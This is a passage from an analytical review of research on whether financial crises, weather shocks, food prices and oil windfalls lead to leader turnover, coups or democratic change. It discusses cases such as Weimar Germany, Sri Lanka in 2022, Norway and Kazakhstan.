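National leaders' higher risk of losing office passed quickly. Of those still in office six months after a crash, about 10% left in the next six months, which is no more than usual. The difference in departures over the full 12 months is not statistically significant when compared with all other periods, but it is clearer when the comparison is limited to countries that had a crash at some point.

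Frankel found the effect mainly in middle-income countries. No leader of a rich country in the sample lost office within a year of a devaluation. Turnover was about the same whether or not the IMF had imposed a programme, so unpopular IMF conditions do not explain the effect, but broken promises might. In 24 crashes for which Frankel searched local newspapers, four of the six leaders whose governments had just ruled out a devaluation lost office within a year, compared with seven of the other 18. A gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in four. Frankel's comparison of the 7 in 18 with the much lower normal rate of turnover is misleading, because the 24 cases were chosen so that about half of the leaders had lost office.

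Borensztein and Panizza's best-known result is that the national leader changed in 11 of 22 defaults by democracies between 1980 and 2003, which they describe as more than twice the normal rate. But they count changes over two years, the year of the default and the year after, and compare them with a one-year rate. At Frankel's normal rate, about 37% of countries would change leaders in two years. The relative risk is therefore nearer 1.4, and with only 22 cases even that could be due to chance.

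They also found that ruling parties lost votes after 18 of 19 defaults, with an average loss of 16 percentage points across all 19. One of these losses looks like a mistake. The table shows Jamaica's ruling party falling from 41% in 1980 to zero in 1983, but those figures fit the opposition, which boycotted the 1983 election. The boycott also inflated the government's 1983 share, which the table uses as the starting point for the government's next loss. Without the two Jamaican entries, the average loss is 13 points. That is still large, but governments often lose votes without a default, and the study gives no figure for normal times.

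A later study, *Political Responsibility for Different Crises* (Lvovskiy and Shakhnov, 2018), finds smaller effects for some crises. It accounts for election dates and measures how much each crisis changes the yearly probability that the national leader leaves office.

| Crisis | Change in yearly probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Default on foreign debt | +5 points | −6 to +16 |
| Currency crash | +3 points | −1 to +8 |
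| Banking crisis in the previous year | +10 points | +3 to +17 |
| Default on domestic debt | +34 points | +18 to +50 |

Lvovskiy and Shakhnov conclude that defaulting on foreign creditors has no effect on turnover, but their interval is too wide to support that conclusion. Their interval for currency crashes is wide enough to include Frankel's estimate of 6 points. The larger estimates for banking crises and domestic default make sense, because these crises cost a country's own residents their savings.

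### Lost elections, resignations and coups

None of these studies reports irregular removals separately. Lvovskiy and Shakhnov write that banking crises and domestic defaults also lead to irregular exits such as coups, but their results combine every kind of exit.

By a rough count, only one of the 11 changes of leader in Borensztein and Panizza's table was clearly irregular. In Ecuador, junior officers and indigenous protesters drove out President Jamil Mahuad in January 2000, a few months after the country defaulted on its bonds. Most of the other changes followed scheduled elections.

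Irregular removal was more common among the 11 leaders who lost office in Frankel's newspaper sample. I count four cases:

 the Argentine coup of March 1976, the Argentine junta's removal of General Roberto Viola in 1981, the ousting of Sierra Leone's military rulers by Nigerian-led troops in 1998, and the coup that removed Venezuela's Hugo Chávez for two days in 2002. The other seven left legally, and three of them, in Mexico and South Korea, had simply reached the end of their single terms. These lists support the view that most exits after a financial crisis are legal, but they are too small to give a relative risk for irregular removal.

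Causation also runs the other way. Shea and Poast (2020), in *Leaders and Default*, found that between 1875 and 2015 an irregular change of leader raised the odds of a new default by more than 300%. They argue that leaders who expect to lose power soon care less about the country's future credit and can more easily blame their predecessors. Some of the association between default and coups therefore comes from coups that led to defaults.

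### Voting after financial crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies since 1870. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% on average, equivalent to a rise from 10% to 13% of the vote. Parliaments also became more fragmented, which made it harder to govern.

DeLong (2015), in *Must-Read*, quotes their finding that these effects do not follow normal recessions or severe non-financial shocks. One possible reason is that people blame bankers and politicians for a financial crisis but see other shocks as bad luck. The increase is too small to bring down a regime by itself, but it could matter where extremists are already close to power.

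### Germany in 1923 and 1930–32

Germany had two economic disasters within a decade, and the republic survived the first. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, and the government printed money to support striking workers there. By November one dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks. Economists usually define such hyperinflation as prices rising by more than 50% a month. Communists rose in Hamburg in October and Adolf Hitler attempted a putsch in Munich in November, but both failed. President Friedrich Ebert gave emergency powers to the army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, who gave them back the following February. A new currency ended the inflation within weeks, and in 1928 the Nazis won only 2.6% of the vote.

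From 1930 to 1932 prices fell instead, by about a fifth, which made debts harder to repay. Registered unemployment reached six million. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning responded by cutting spending and raising taxes, much of it by emergency decree. The Nazi share of the vote rose to 18% in September 1930 and 37% in July 1932.

Local studies link the Nazis' rise to economic policy and bank failures. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022), by Sebastian Doerr and coauthors, compares cities by how heavily their firms depended on Danatbank, a large bank that failed in July 1931. In the more dependent cities, incomes fell further and the Nazi vote rose more. Nazi propaganda blamed the crisis on Jews, and Danatbank had a prominent Jewish manager. The effect on the Nazi vote was stronger in cities with a history of antisemitism, which suggests that the political result of a bank failure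 depends partly on whom people are ready to blame.

In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Gregori Galofré-Vilà and his coauthors compared about a thousand districts in the four elections from 1930 to 1933. Where austerity was one standard deviation more severe, the Nazi vote was roughly 2 to 5 percentage points higher. The pattern was similar among neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, so regional differences are less likely to explain the result.

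Both studies explain why the Nazis got more votes in some places than in others, but not why the republic fell. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, and their vote had fallen to 33% by November 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933 on the advice of conservatives who expected to control him. In 1923 the men with emergency powers had defended the republic, but by 1932 those around Hindenburg wanted to replace it. The length of the second crisis probably mattered too, but we can't tell how much from one country's history.

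Hyperinflation elsewhere has not reliably removed leaders either. Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe and Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela both stayed in power for years after it ended. Argentina's Raúl Alfonsín handed over power five months early in 1989, but to an elected successor.

### Sri Lanka in 2022

Sri Lanka's official foreign currency reserves fell from $7.6 billion at the end of 2019 to $1.9 billion in March 2022, and the country could not freely spend most of what remained. It ran short of fuel, medicine and cooking gas. The table counts days from when Sri Lanka suspended payments on its foreign debt.

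| Date in 2022 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | −36 | The central bank stops defending the rupee, which soon loses over 40% of its value |
| 31 March | −12 | Protesters gather at President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's home |
| 12 April | 0 | The government suspends payments on most foreign debt |
| 9 May | 27 | The prime minister, Mahinda Rajapaksa, the president's brother, resigns after his supporters attack protesters |
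| 9 July | 88 | Crowds storm the president's official residence |
| 13 July | 92 | The president flees to the Maldives on a military aircraft |
| 14 July | 93 | The president resigns by email from Singapore |
| 20 July | 99 | Parliament elects Ranil Wickremesinghe to finish the term |

An event study would count this as a leader lost within six months of a default. But the protests began before the default, and the shortage of foreign currency caused both. The case also shows why legal exits are hard to separate from irregular ones. Rajapaksa formally resigned, but only after a crowd had taken over his residence, so the exit looks irregular under Archigos's definition. The regime survived. Soldiers did not take power, parliament followed the constitution, and in 2024 voters peacefully elected an opposition candidate, Anura Kumara Dissanayake.

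### Bolivia and Paraguay in 2026

Two South American crises in 2026 also led to changes in office without a coup. In one, Bolivia's legislature censured the economy minister, José Gabriel Espinoza, during a currency crisis, and President Rodrigo Paz replaced him within hours, according to 24EcoNews' *Currency crisis and political upheaval collide as Bolivia swaps economy ministers* (2026). This fits the higher turnover of economic officials after currency crashes, since a president can dismiss a minister and stay in office.

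Paraguay's president, Santiago Peña, resigned in early November after the collapse of Ueno Bank, which left three million people without access to their accounts in a country of fewer than seven million (Euronews, *Paraguayan president resigns amid bank collapse*, 2026). Peña also had links to the banking scandal, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Paraguay's Trump-aligned president resigns amid bank crisis* (2026), so the scandal may have contributed as much to his resignation as the economic damage did. The currency then fell faster against the dollar than any other in the world that week (24EcoNews, *Guaraní plunges as Ueno Bank collapse triggers state finance reckoning*, 2026). Even if that fall becomes large enough to count as a crash, a study that only counts departures from the day of the crash onward will miss Peña's.

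## Natural experiments with weather and food prices

Comparing good economic years with bad ones cannot rule out that political trouble caused the recession. Researchers avoid this problem by studying income losses caused by weather, which political trouble does not affect. They estimate far larger effects of lost income on coups, civil conflict and democratization, but some of these estimates have held up much better than others.

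### The method in two steps

Suppose researchers have data on 200 normal and 200 dry country-years from farming countries. The economy grows by 4% in the average normal year and not at all in the average dry one. Soldiers attempt a coup in 10 of the normal years (5%) and 14 of the dry ones (7%).

The first step predicts growth from rainfall alone. It assigns every normal year a growth rate of 4% and every dry year 0%, regardless of actual growth. The second step relates coup attempts to this predicted growth. The risk of a coup attempt is 2 percentage points higher when predicted growth is 4 points lower, so each point of growth lost to drought adds half a point to the risk. Recessions that began because investors feared a coup do not distort the result, because they are about equally common in dry and normal years.

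The calculation is valid only if rain affects coups solely through income. Suppose dry roads also make it easier for rebel troops to reach the capital, and this accounts for one of the two extra points of risk. The true effect of income is then a quarter of a point, half the estimate. The error is larger when rain has less effect on income. If a dry year cut growth by only 1 point, the same two extra points of risk would give an estimate of 2 points per point of growth, and 1 of those would be due to the dry roads.

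When rain has only a small effect on income, chance can also distort the results more. Economists check for this with the F-statistic, which measures how clearly the instrument (here, rain) predicts the suspected cause (income). As a rule of thumb, a value below 10 suggests that the instrument is weak.

### Rain and civil conflict

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) made rainfall popular as an instrument. It covered civil conflict, which can bring down a regime but often does not, in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. In the median country, farmers irrigated only 1% of cropland, so harvests depended heavily on rain. A conflict that killed at least 25 people in battle was under way in 27% of country-years.

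Miguel and colleagues estimated that a five-point drop in growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 points, from 27% to about 40%. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 24 points and is probably too narrow, because the F-statistic was only 4.5. They also found that next year's rain did not predict this year's growth. If it had, that would have been a sign of a problem with the data or the model.

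Ciccone (2011), in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected that they had measured a rainfall shock as the change from the previous year. Suppose a country normally gets 1,000 mm of rain, gets 1,300 mm one year and returns to 1,000 mm the next. The method treats the 23% fall as a bad shock, even though rainfall in the second year was normal. Ciccone reran the analysis with the amount of rain in each year. Conflicts were no more likely to break out after a dry year, but they were more likely two years after a wet one, which is hard to explain by lost income. In data extended to 2009, rain and conflict had no robust relationship.

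Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that the main result survives when the instrument is the amount of rain. A drop in growth of five percentage points then raises the chance of conflict by about 9.5 percentage points, an estimate that is borderline statistically significant. They also defended using year-to-year changes in rainfall, since people may react to losing what they had the year before. The data are consistent with this explanation but too imprecise to confirm it.

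Miguel and Satyanath point out that rain stopped predicting African economic growth after 1999, when the F-statistic falls to 0.8. This is a fair defence of the theory against the newer data, but it also means that researchers cannot use rainfall to test whether income affects recent African conflicts. Miguel and Satyanath concede that results for the same years can change when the rainfall and conflict data are revised. Khalifa and Henning reproduced the original finding, then found it sensitive to changes in the data and the statistical model.

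Part of the confusion may come from treating a very wet year as the opposite of a drought, when floods ruin crops too. *Adverse rainfall shocks and civil war* counts only rain that falls on farmland during the growing season. In African countries, conflict was more common after very dry and very wet seasons, both of which had poor harvests. In a model that assumes a straight-line relationship, the two extremes would partly cancel out. The link between bad harvests and conflict is therefore plausible, but the 12-point estimate is too fragile to use as a forecast.

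### Bad weather and democratic change

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts that a brief loss of income can force an autocratic elite to share power. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) tests this with data from sub-Saharan Africa for 1980 to 2004. It uses the Polity score, which rates countries from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic), and counts a transition when an autocracy's score rises above zero. Such transitions occurred in 3.6% of the years in which a country was an autocracy.

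In these autocracies, 10% less rain lowered income by about 0.95% and raised the chance of a transition a year later by 1.25 percentage points. That works out to 1.3 percentage points for each 1% of income lost. When Brückner and Ciccone compared income and transitions directly, without using rainfall, they found no clear relationship.

They name two ways their condition might fail. Flooded roads could keep protesters from gathering, so dry weather would help the opposition regardless of incomes. Drought also drives young men from the countryside into towns, where it is easier to organize. To look for such effects, they examined countries with small farm sectors, where rain had no clear effect on income. Rain had no clear effect on democracy there either, as one would expect if it works through income. But the estimates for countries with small and large farm sectors are so imprecise that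 the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Brückner and Ciccone used Polity scores, which measure moves towards democracy whether or not the incumbent guided them. Djuve and Knutsen looked for changes that the incumbent had guided, so their finding that economic crises did not systematically lead incumbents to liberalize does not necessarily contradict the Polity result. Mali, one of Brückner and Ciccone's examples, held free elections in 1992 after a drought. But soldiers had overthrown the president, Moussa Traoré, in March 1991 after his forces shot protesters, and the officers who took over organized the elections. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite concedes democracy to avoid an overthrow, so Mali fits the timing of the theory better than its mechanism.

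Burke and Leigh (2010), in *Do output contractions trigger democratic change?*, extended the question beyond Africa and added temperature, which predicted growth better than rain did. They counted a country as moving towards democracy when its Polity score began a rise of at least three points within three years. In their main sample, this happened in about 4% of the years in which a country was not already highly democratic. According to Good Authority's *Drought and Democratization* (2010), their main estimate is that a six-percentage-point drop in growth raises an autocracy's chance of such a change in the next year by 8 percentage points. That would roughly triple the normal rate, although the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 16 points. Burke and Leigh found no clear effect on moves away from democracy.

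Their estimates for sub-Saharan Africa and the rest of the world are almost identical, at about 1.1 points for each point of growth. Neither is precise enough to be statistically significant by itself, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the effect exists outside Africa.

A later paper, *Rainfall, Agricultural Output and Persistent Democratization*, suggests that in the world's most agricultural countries, democratic transitions outlasted the rainfall shocks that set them off, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts. Very wet seasons also led to democratization in this study, whereas Brückner and Ciccone had found that democratic change declined steadily as rainfall rose.

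### Kim's estimates for coups

Kim (2016), in *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups*, applied the method to the coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's list, using both rainfall and temperature. Because income figures for poor countries are so unreliable, Kim repeated the analysis with four standard sources, whose growth rates have correlations of only 0.49 to 0.78.

With all four sources, a fall in growth caused by weather made a coup attempt more likely. A drop of one standard deviation, or 6 to 8 percentage points, raised the probability by about 9 to 11 points. Without the weather instrument, the estimated increase was only 0.08 to 0.6 points. Kim also found that part of the effect worked through popular protest.

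If the normal rate in Kim's data was close to the worldwide average of about 5 attempts per 100 country-years, the instrumented estimate implies a relative risk of about 3, compared with between 1.02 and 1.12 for the ordinary estimate. Instrumented estimates are also larger in the other weather studies, partly because errors in income figures pull ordinary estimates towards zero. The table gives the percentage-point change in each event's probability when income or growth is one point lower.

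| Study | Event | Normal rate | With weather as instrument | Without instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miguel and colleagues | Civil conflict under way | 27% | +2.6 | −0.1 |
| Brückner and Ciccone | Transition to democracy | 3.6% | +1.3 | −0.1 |
| Burke and Leigh | Start of a marked rise in democracy | 4.1% | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Kim | Coup attempt | About 5% worldwide | About +1.4 | +0.01 to +0.1 |

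Kim's headline figure is for a much larger income shock than weather normally causes. Brückner and Ciccone found that 10% less rain lowers African incomes by about 0.8%. At that rate, rainfall would have to drop by more than half to cut income by 6%. Heat can add to the damage, but most weather shocks in the data must have reduced income by far less. The estimate of 9 to 11 points therefore depends on the assumption that a shock's effect is proportional to its size. The last row of the table is closer to what Kim could observe.

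Kim used movements in the world oil price as a source of lasting changes in income and found little effect on coups. This supports the theory that plotters hold back when a permanent loss has made office less valuable. But the contrast with drought could also reflect who loses the income, as well as how long the loss lasts. Drought first hurts farmers and people who buy food, while a fall in the oil price first hurts the government's budget, and oil revenue may itself help autocrats survive.

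Burke and Leigh found a similar contrast for democratic change. The effect was 1.6 points for growth driven by weather and nearly zero for growth driven by export prices. The second estimate has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Drought, protest and coups in 39 African countries

A drought might also lead to a coup by bringing people into the streets, whether or not national income falls. *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters* (Gerling 2017) studied this in 39 sub-Saharan countries from 1990 to 2007. It used drought to predict the number of days of urban protest in each country each year, then related the predicted protest to coup attempts. In West Africa, drought raised the probability of a coup attempt by about 5.5 percentage points through its effect on urban protest, which would roughly double the average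 risk of 5.6%.

Almost all of this effect comes from West Africa, where Gerling's estimate implies that drought multiplied the number of urban protest days by about 14. Gerling reports this as about 14 additional days, but the model uses the logarithm of protest days, so the estimate is a multiplier. Elsewhere the increase was less than 50%, and droughts were not followed by noticeably more coup attempts.

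Gerling's definition of drought is also a problem, because it counts any year with less than about 459 mm of rain as a drought in every country. A desert country may be below that threshold every year, and a wet country may never be. The model compares each country only with itself, so such countries don't affect the estimate. The result depends on the countries that crossed the threshold, and there may be few of them.

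Gerling separated coup attempts by outcome and found that protest had a clear effect only on failed attempts, which it increased. Officers may overestimate how much a protest has weakened the government, or how warmly the crowd would welcome them. If the same pattern holds more widely, anyone who judges the danger to a regime by the number of coup attempts after a bad harvest will overestimate it.

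Gerling and Kim also rely on assumptions that are hard to reconcile. Kim assumes that weather affects coups only through income, while Gerling assumes that drought affects them only through urban protest, once economic growth is taken into account. Both assumptions could hold if drought lowered income and the loss of income caused the protests. But drought did not predict growth in Gerling's data, so in West Africa at least, it may have led to protest in some other way. Gerling suggests that it did so through food prices, which were higher in the more drought-prone countries of West and southern Africa but not in those of central and eastern Africa.

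### Food prices and export prices

World food prices provide a separate test, because few poor countries are large enough to influence them. Rabah Arezki and Markus Brückner's *Food Prices and Political Instability* (2011) used data on more than 120 countries from 1970 to 2007. It found that in low-income countries, rising world food prices led to more demonstrations, riots and civil conflict, and weakened democratic institutions. It found no significant effects in rich countries, where people spend a much smaller share of their income on food.

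Marc Bellemare's *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest* (2015) used natural disasters as an instrument for food prices in monthly global data from 1990 to 2011. Higher prices increased unrest, but more volatile prices did not. Bellemare measured unrest by counting news reports that connected it with food, and journalists may make that connection more readily when prices are already in the news. Disasters can also cause unrest directly, for example when a government mishandles relief.

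Both studies link expensive food to disorder, but neither provides a relative risk for coups or regime breakdown. Arezki and Brückner found that democratic institutions weakened when food prices rose, while Brückner and Ciccone found that they improved after drought. Hardship may make a change in the rules more likely without determining whether it strengthens or weakens democracy.

The evidence on export prices is weaker. Bazzi and Blattman found that export price shocks did not affect the outbreak of conflict, which seemed to count against the idea that lost income leads to war. But Ciccone (2020), in *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak*, used their dataset and concluded that falling prices had set off civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa and in a wider sample.

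The two analyses disagree because they combine the prices of a country's exports into an index differently. Ciccone gives each product a fixed weight based on its share of exports. If the weights change from year to year, politics can affect the index. For instance, if fighting near a copper mine halts production, copper loses weight in the index, and a later fall in its price has little effect. Fixed weights avoid this problem but become outdated when a country starts exporting something new. Because the conclusion depends on this choice, export prices cannot be used to determine whether lost income causes civil war, and neither analysis measures coups.

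### Other routes from rain to politics

Heather Sarsons's *Rainfall and Conflict* (2015) used data from India to test the assumption that rain affects conflict only through income. Irrigation dams protect farms in the districts downstream, so incomes there depend much less on rain. If the assumption held, rainfall shocks should have had little effect on riots in those districts. But they predicted riots between Hindus and Muslims about as well there as elsewhere. Rain must therefore have affected riots in some other way, such as by causing people to move in from poorer districts or by keeping crowds at home. The study concerns local riots, so it does not prove that the national estimates for Africa are wrong, but it is a better test of the assumption than Brückner and Ciccone's comparison of countries with large and small farm sectors.

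Jonathan Mellon's *Rain, Rain, Go Away* reviews studies that use weather as an instrument and lists nearly 200 variables that researchers had linked to weather. Each is a possible route from weather to politics that bypasses income. Many of these routes may be trivial, so the list does not show that any particular estimate is badly wrong. But rain has only a small effect on income, so even a minor direct effect on politics can distort the result considerably.

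A narrower claim is that bad weather makes political change more likely in poor farming countries, by whatever route. This avoids the problem because it only requires the weather to be random. Brückner and Ciccone's link between drought and democratization has the most support in this form, because the later study of agricultural countries also found it. The link between rain and civil conflict is less secure, since it depends on the measure of rain and the years studied.

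Kim's result holds with four different sources of income data, so bad weather probably leads to more coup attempts. The size of the increase is uncertain, and there is no good evidence that more attempts succeed. Kim's estimate also applies mainly to countries where weather strongly affects income. Miguel and colleagues found no robust link between rain and growth in industrialized countries, so researchers cannot use rainfall to estimate how a recession would affect the risk of a coup there.

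## Natural experiments with oil and other windfalls

Oil discoveries and changes in export prices provide another set of natural experiments. Oil is the best-studied source of windfall income, which a government receives without taxing its people's work. Autocrats with a lot of oil tend to last longer in office. Researchers disagree more about whether oil also prevents democracy.

### A richer ruler and a richer prize

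*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) describes how oil money can protect an autocrat. The government keeps taxes low and spends heavily, so people have less reason to demand a say. It also pays the armed forces enough to keep them loyal, and uses them to suppress protests. Around the time of the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia offered $130 billion for higher wages and unemployment benefits, and Kuwait gave its citizens 1,000 dinars each and free food, according to the campaign group Oil Change International. Both monarchies survived. Libya also had plenty of oil, but rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Qaddafi that year.

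Windfall income also makes office more attractive to rivals. *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2016) models a ruler who divides resource income between consumption and protecting his hold on power, by means ranging from buying votes to violent repression.

In a simplified, invented model, a challenge succeeds with probability 0.5 × e^(−B/10), where B is the ruler's spending on protection. If office is worth V, the ruler chooses B to minimize B plus the expected loss, which is V times that probability. The best choice is to spend nothing when V is 20 or less, and 10 × ln(V/20) when V is above 20.

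| Value of office | Spending on protection | Chance that a challenge succeeds | Challenger's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 50% | 10 |
| 40 | 6.9 | 25% | 10 |
| 80 | 13.9 | 12.5% | 10 |
| 160 | 20.8 | 6.3% | 10 |

Each time the value of office doubles, a challenger's chance of winning it halves, so the challenger's expected gain stays the same. A windfall of a given size also adds less to the ruler's spending when office is already worth more. Raising the value of office from 20 to 40 adds 6.9 units of spending, but raising it from 80 to 100 adds only 2.2.

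Langø, Bell and Wolford (2022), in *Oil discovery, oil production, and coups d'état*, argue that oil's two effects, raising the value of office and paying for the ruler's protection, offset each other only once the money has arrived. For example, if a discovery raises the value of office from 20 to 80 but will bring in no revenue for five years, the ruler cannot yet pay for more protection. A challenge still has a 50% chance of success, so its expected gain rises from 10 to 40. Plotters therefore have the most reason to act between the discovery and the first revenue.

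### The dispute over oil and democracy

The political scientist Michael Ross made the best-known case that oil hinders democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo objected that comparing countries this way confuses the effects of oil with those of other lasting differences between them. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been an autocracy even without oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800 to 2006. They studied 53 countries that relied on resources and found that as resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in 8 of them and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

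In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reply that most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments renegotiated contracts or nationalized the industry. They cite an estimate that the governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

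They also object that studying oil countries alone cannot show the effect of oil, because those countries might have become more democratic without it. The table gives these countries' yearly rates of transition to democracy, using Haber and Menaldo's own data.

| Period | Countries below $500 of oil per person | Countries above $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

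With the threshold at $100, the rate for oil producers hardly changed between the two periods (1.74% and 1.56%), while the rate elsewhere more than doubled. Oil seems mainly to have helped autocracies survive a worldwide wave of democratization.

Haber and Menaldo's criticism applies to these raw rates, since many large producers are Gulf monarchies. Andersen and Ross therefore added a break in 1980 to a model with country and year controls. In that model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. If the break comes in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Haber and Menaldo had also compared oil producers with their neighbours. When Andersen and Ross added the 1980 break to four versions of that test, oil had a clear negative effect in three.

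Andersen and Ross make the stronger case for recent decades, but the size of the effect depends heavily on where they place the break. They also admit that they cannot prove nationalization caused the break. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner suggest that oil may harm democracy only in certain periods and places.

### Discoveries and price changes

Governments can choose to look for oil, but they can't choose when they will find a huge field. *More Oil, Less Democracy* (Tsui 2011) used differences in the timing and size of discoveries around the world to estimate oil's effect on democracy. Discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades. The effect was larger for high-quality oil that was cheap to extract. The estimate was less precise when Tsui measured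 oil per person, which fits poorly with the theory that rulers buy off their citizens, because the same amount of oil buys less support in a larger population.

Few discoveries are close to that large. If the effect is proportional to size, a field of 500 million barrels, the usual minimum for a "giant", would lower the score by only 0.1 points.

Caselli and Tesei identified the main export commodity of each of 131 countries from 1962 to 2009, such as oil in Nigeria or coffee in El Salvador, and related the average growth in its world price over three years to later changes in the country's Polity score. Price rises had no clear effect in democracies, but autocracies became more autocratic after them, especially those that had been relatively mild.

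Caselli and Tesei report that a 10% price increase eventually lowers the score by 1.65 points in a weak autocracy (one that scores −2) and by 0.8 points in a stronger one (−6). These figures look too high for a single price rise, because they match the paper's coefficients only if the price keeps growing 10% faster every year. By the same coefficients, a single 10% rise lowers the weak autocracy's score by about 0.1 points, and doubling the price lowers it by about 1 point.

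Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei, in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, reached the opposite conclusion about oil. When higher oil prices added one percentage point to growth, the Polity score rose by about 0.2 points at first and the chance of a democratic transition rose by 0.4 percentage points. Caselli and Tesei note that the study did not separate democracies from autocracies, and suggest that its result reflects the weaker response of entrenched autocracies. That could explain a smaller move towards autocracy, but not easily an increase in transitions to democracy. The evidence from oil prices is therefore less settled than the evidence from discoveries.

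### Norway and Kazakhstan

Cabinets answerable to parliament had governed Norway since 1884, long before it struck oil, and it remained a full democracy after its discoveries peaked in 1979. Tsui found that oil had essentially no effect on the democracy score of countries that, like Norway, were already democratic, but lowered it by about 15 points in those that were not.

In Kazakhstan, President Nursultan Nazarbayev already held wide powers when the oil price doubled in about three years. In 2002 he brought in a law with strict requirements for political parties, and the number of legal parties fell from 19 to 8 within a year. Two leaders of the main opposition party went to prison on corruption charges. The country's Polity score dropped from −4 to −6. Caselli and Tesei's coefficients would predict a drop of only about half a point, so the oil price probably wasn't the only cause.

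Their model explains the contrast by how much protection a ruler's money can buy. In the invented example, if spending were only a fifth as effective, the ruler would spend nothing until office was worth 100 rather than 20. Norwegian courts, newspapers and opposition parties make spending on repression close to useless, and a prime minister who loses an election can leave office safely. Nazarbayev could change the rules by decree and had much more to lose by leaving office. Norway was also richer before it found oil, so comparing the two countries cannot separate the effect of institutions from that of income.

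### Oil under land and oil under the sea

Studies had found no link between oil and coups until Nordvik (2019), in *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?*, separated countries with onshore oil, such as Algeria, from those with mostly offshore oil, such as Angola. Geology determines where the oil is, and the world price changes for both groups at the same time. An earlier version with the same title (2014) covers 172 countries from 1900 to 2012.

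Nordvik found that rising oil prices made coups more likely in countries with mostly onshore oil and less likely in those with mostly offshore oil. This is probably because governments with onshore oil build up their armies, and a large army can turn on the ruler. Kim may have found that oil prices had little effect on coups because the two effects cancel out in a sample with both kinds of country. The location of oil is a matter of luck, but onshore and offshore producers may differ in other ways that affect how they respond to a boom.

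*Oil price shocks and conflict escalation* (Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei, 2022) finds a similar contrast for armed conflict, which rising oil prices made worse in countries with onshore oil and eased in those with offshore oil. *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?* (Lei and Michaels, 2011) estimates that giant discoveries since 1946 raised the incidence of internal conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points, and by more in countries that had experienced a conflict or coup in the previous decade.

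### Who survives: the ruler, the ruling group or the autocracy

When Laurent Kabila overthrew Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire in 1997, the ruler and the ruling group both lost power, but the country remained an autocracy. Oil can affect the survival of a ruler, a ruling group and autocracy itself in different ways. Ross's dispute with Haber and Menaldo is only about the survival of autocracy.

*Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (Brausmann and Grieg, 2023) covers more than 500 autocrats and the oil and gas discoveries made between 1868 and 2011. It found that a giant discovery cut an autocrat's hazard of falling to a domestic coup by 30% to 50%. For an autocrat with a 5% yearly risk, this would lower the ten-year risk from 40% to between 22% and 30%. Discoveries early in a ruler's tenure helped more. They helped mostly by delaying coup attempts, and less by making those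 attempts more likely to fail.

A simple comparison of rulers with and without discoveries would exaggerate this effect, because someone who rules for 40 years has more time to find oil than someone who rules for four. Brausmann and Grieg reduce the problem by estimating the time a ruler has left after a discovery, and they control for how intensively the country was exploring. Their result seems to conflict with Langø and colleagues' argument that a new discovery tempts plotters. Both could be right if the danger lasts only until the revenue arrives, since an average over the rest of a ruler's tenure could hide a few risky years.

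In *Oil and Political Survival* (2013), Andersen and Aslaksen examined more than 600 spells in power in up to 152 countries. Oil was associated with longer spells in autocracies and partly democratic countries, but not in democracies. Minerals other than oil and diamonds were associated with shorter spells, so the results for oil may not apply to every windfall.

In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes studied ruling groups by comparing each country with itself over time. More oil made it less likely that a rival autocratic group would take over, but did not clearly reduce the chance of a transition to democracy. Oil income also raised military spending, which may have deterred coups. Together with Brausmann and Grieg's result, this is fairly good evidence that oil protects autocrats from rivals. The evidence that it protects them from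 democracy is weaker and comes mostly from the period since 1980.

### When windfalls end

Andersen, Hamang and Ross studied 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then declined for at least ten years. Their event study follows each country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index from ten years before the peak to twenty years after.

Before the peak, the scores moved with the trend among the other oil producers. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 percentage points above that trend. The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. It was about 8 points in those that peaked earlier, which could be due to chance. Within the later group, the rise was about 20 points in the six largest producers and 14 in the rest, but with so few countries this difference means little. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries were more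 democratic than before, though some of that reflects the worldwide spread of democracy.

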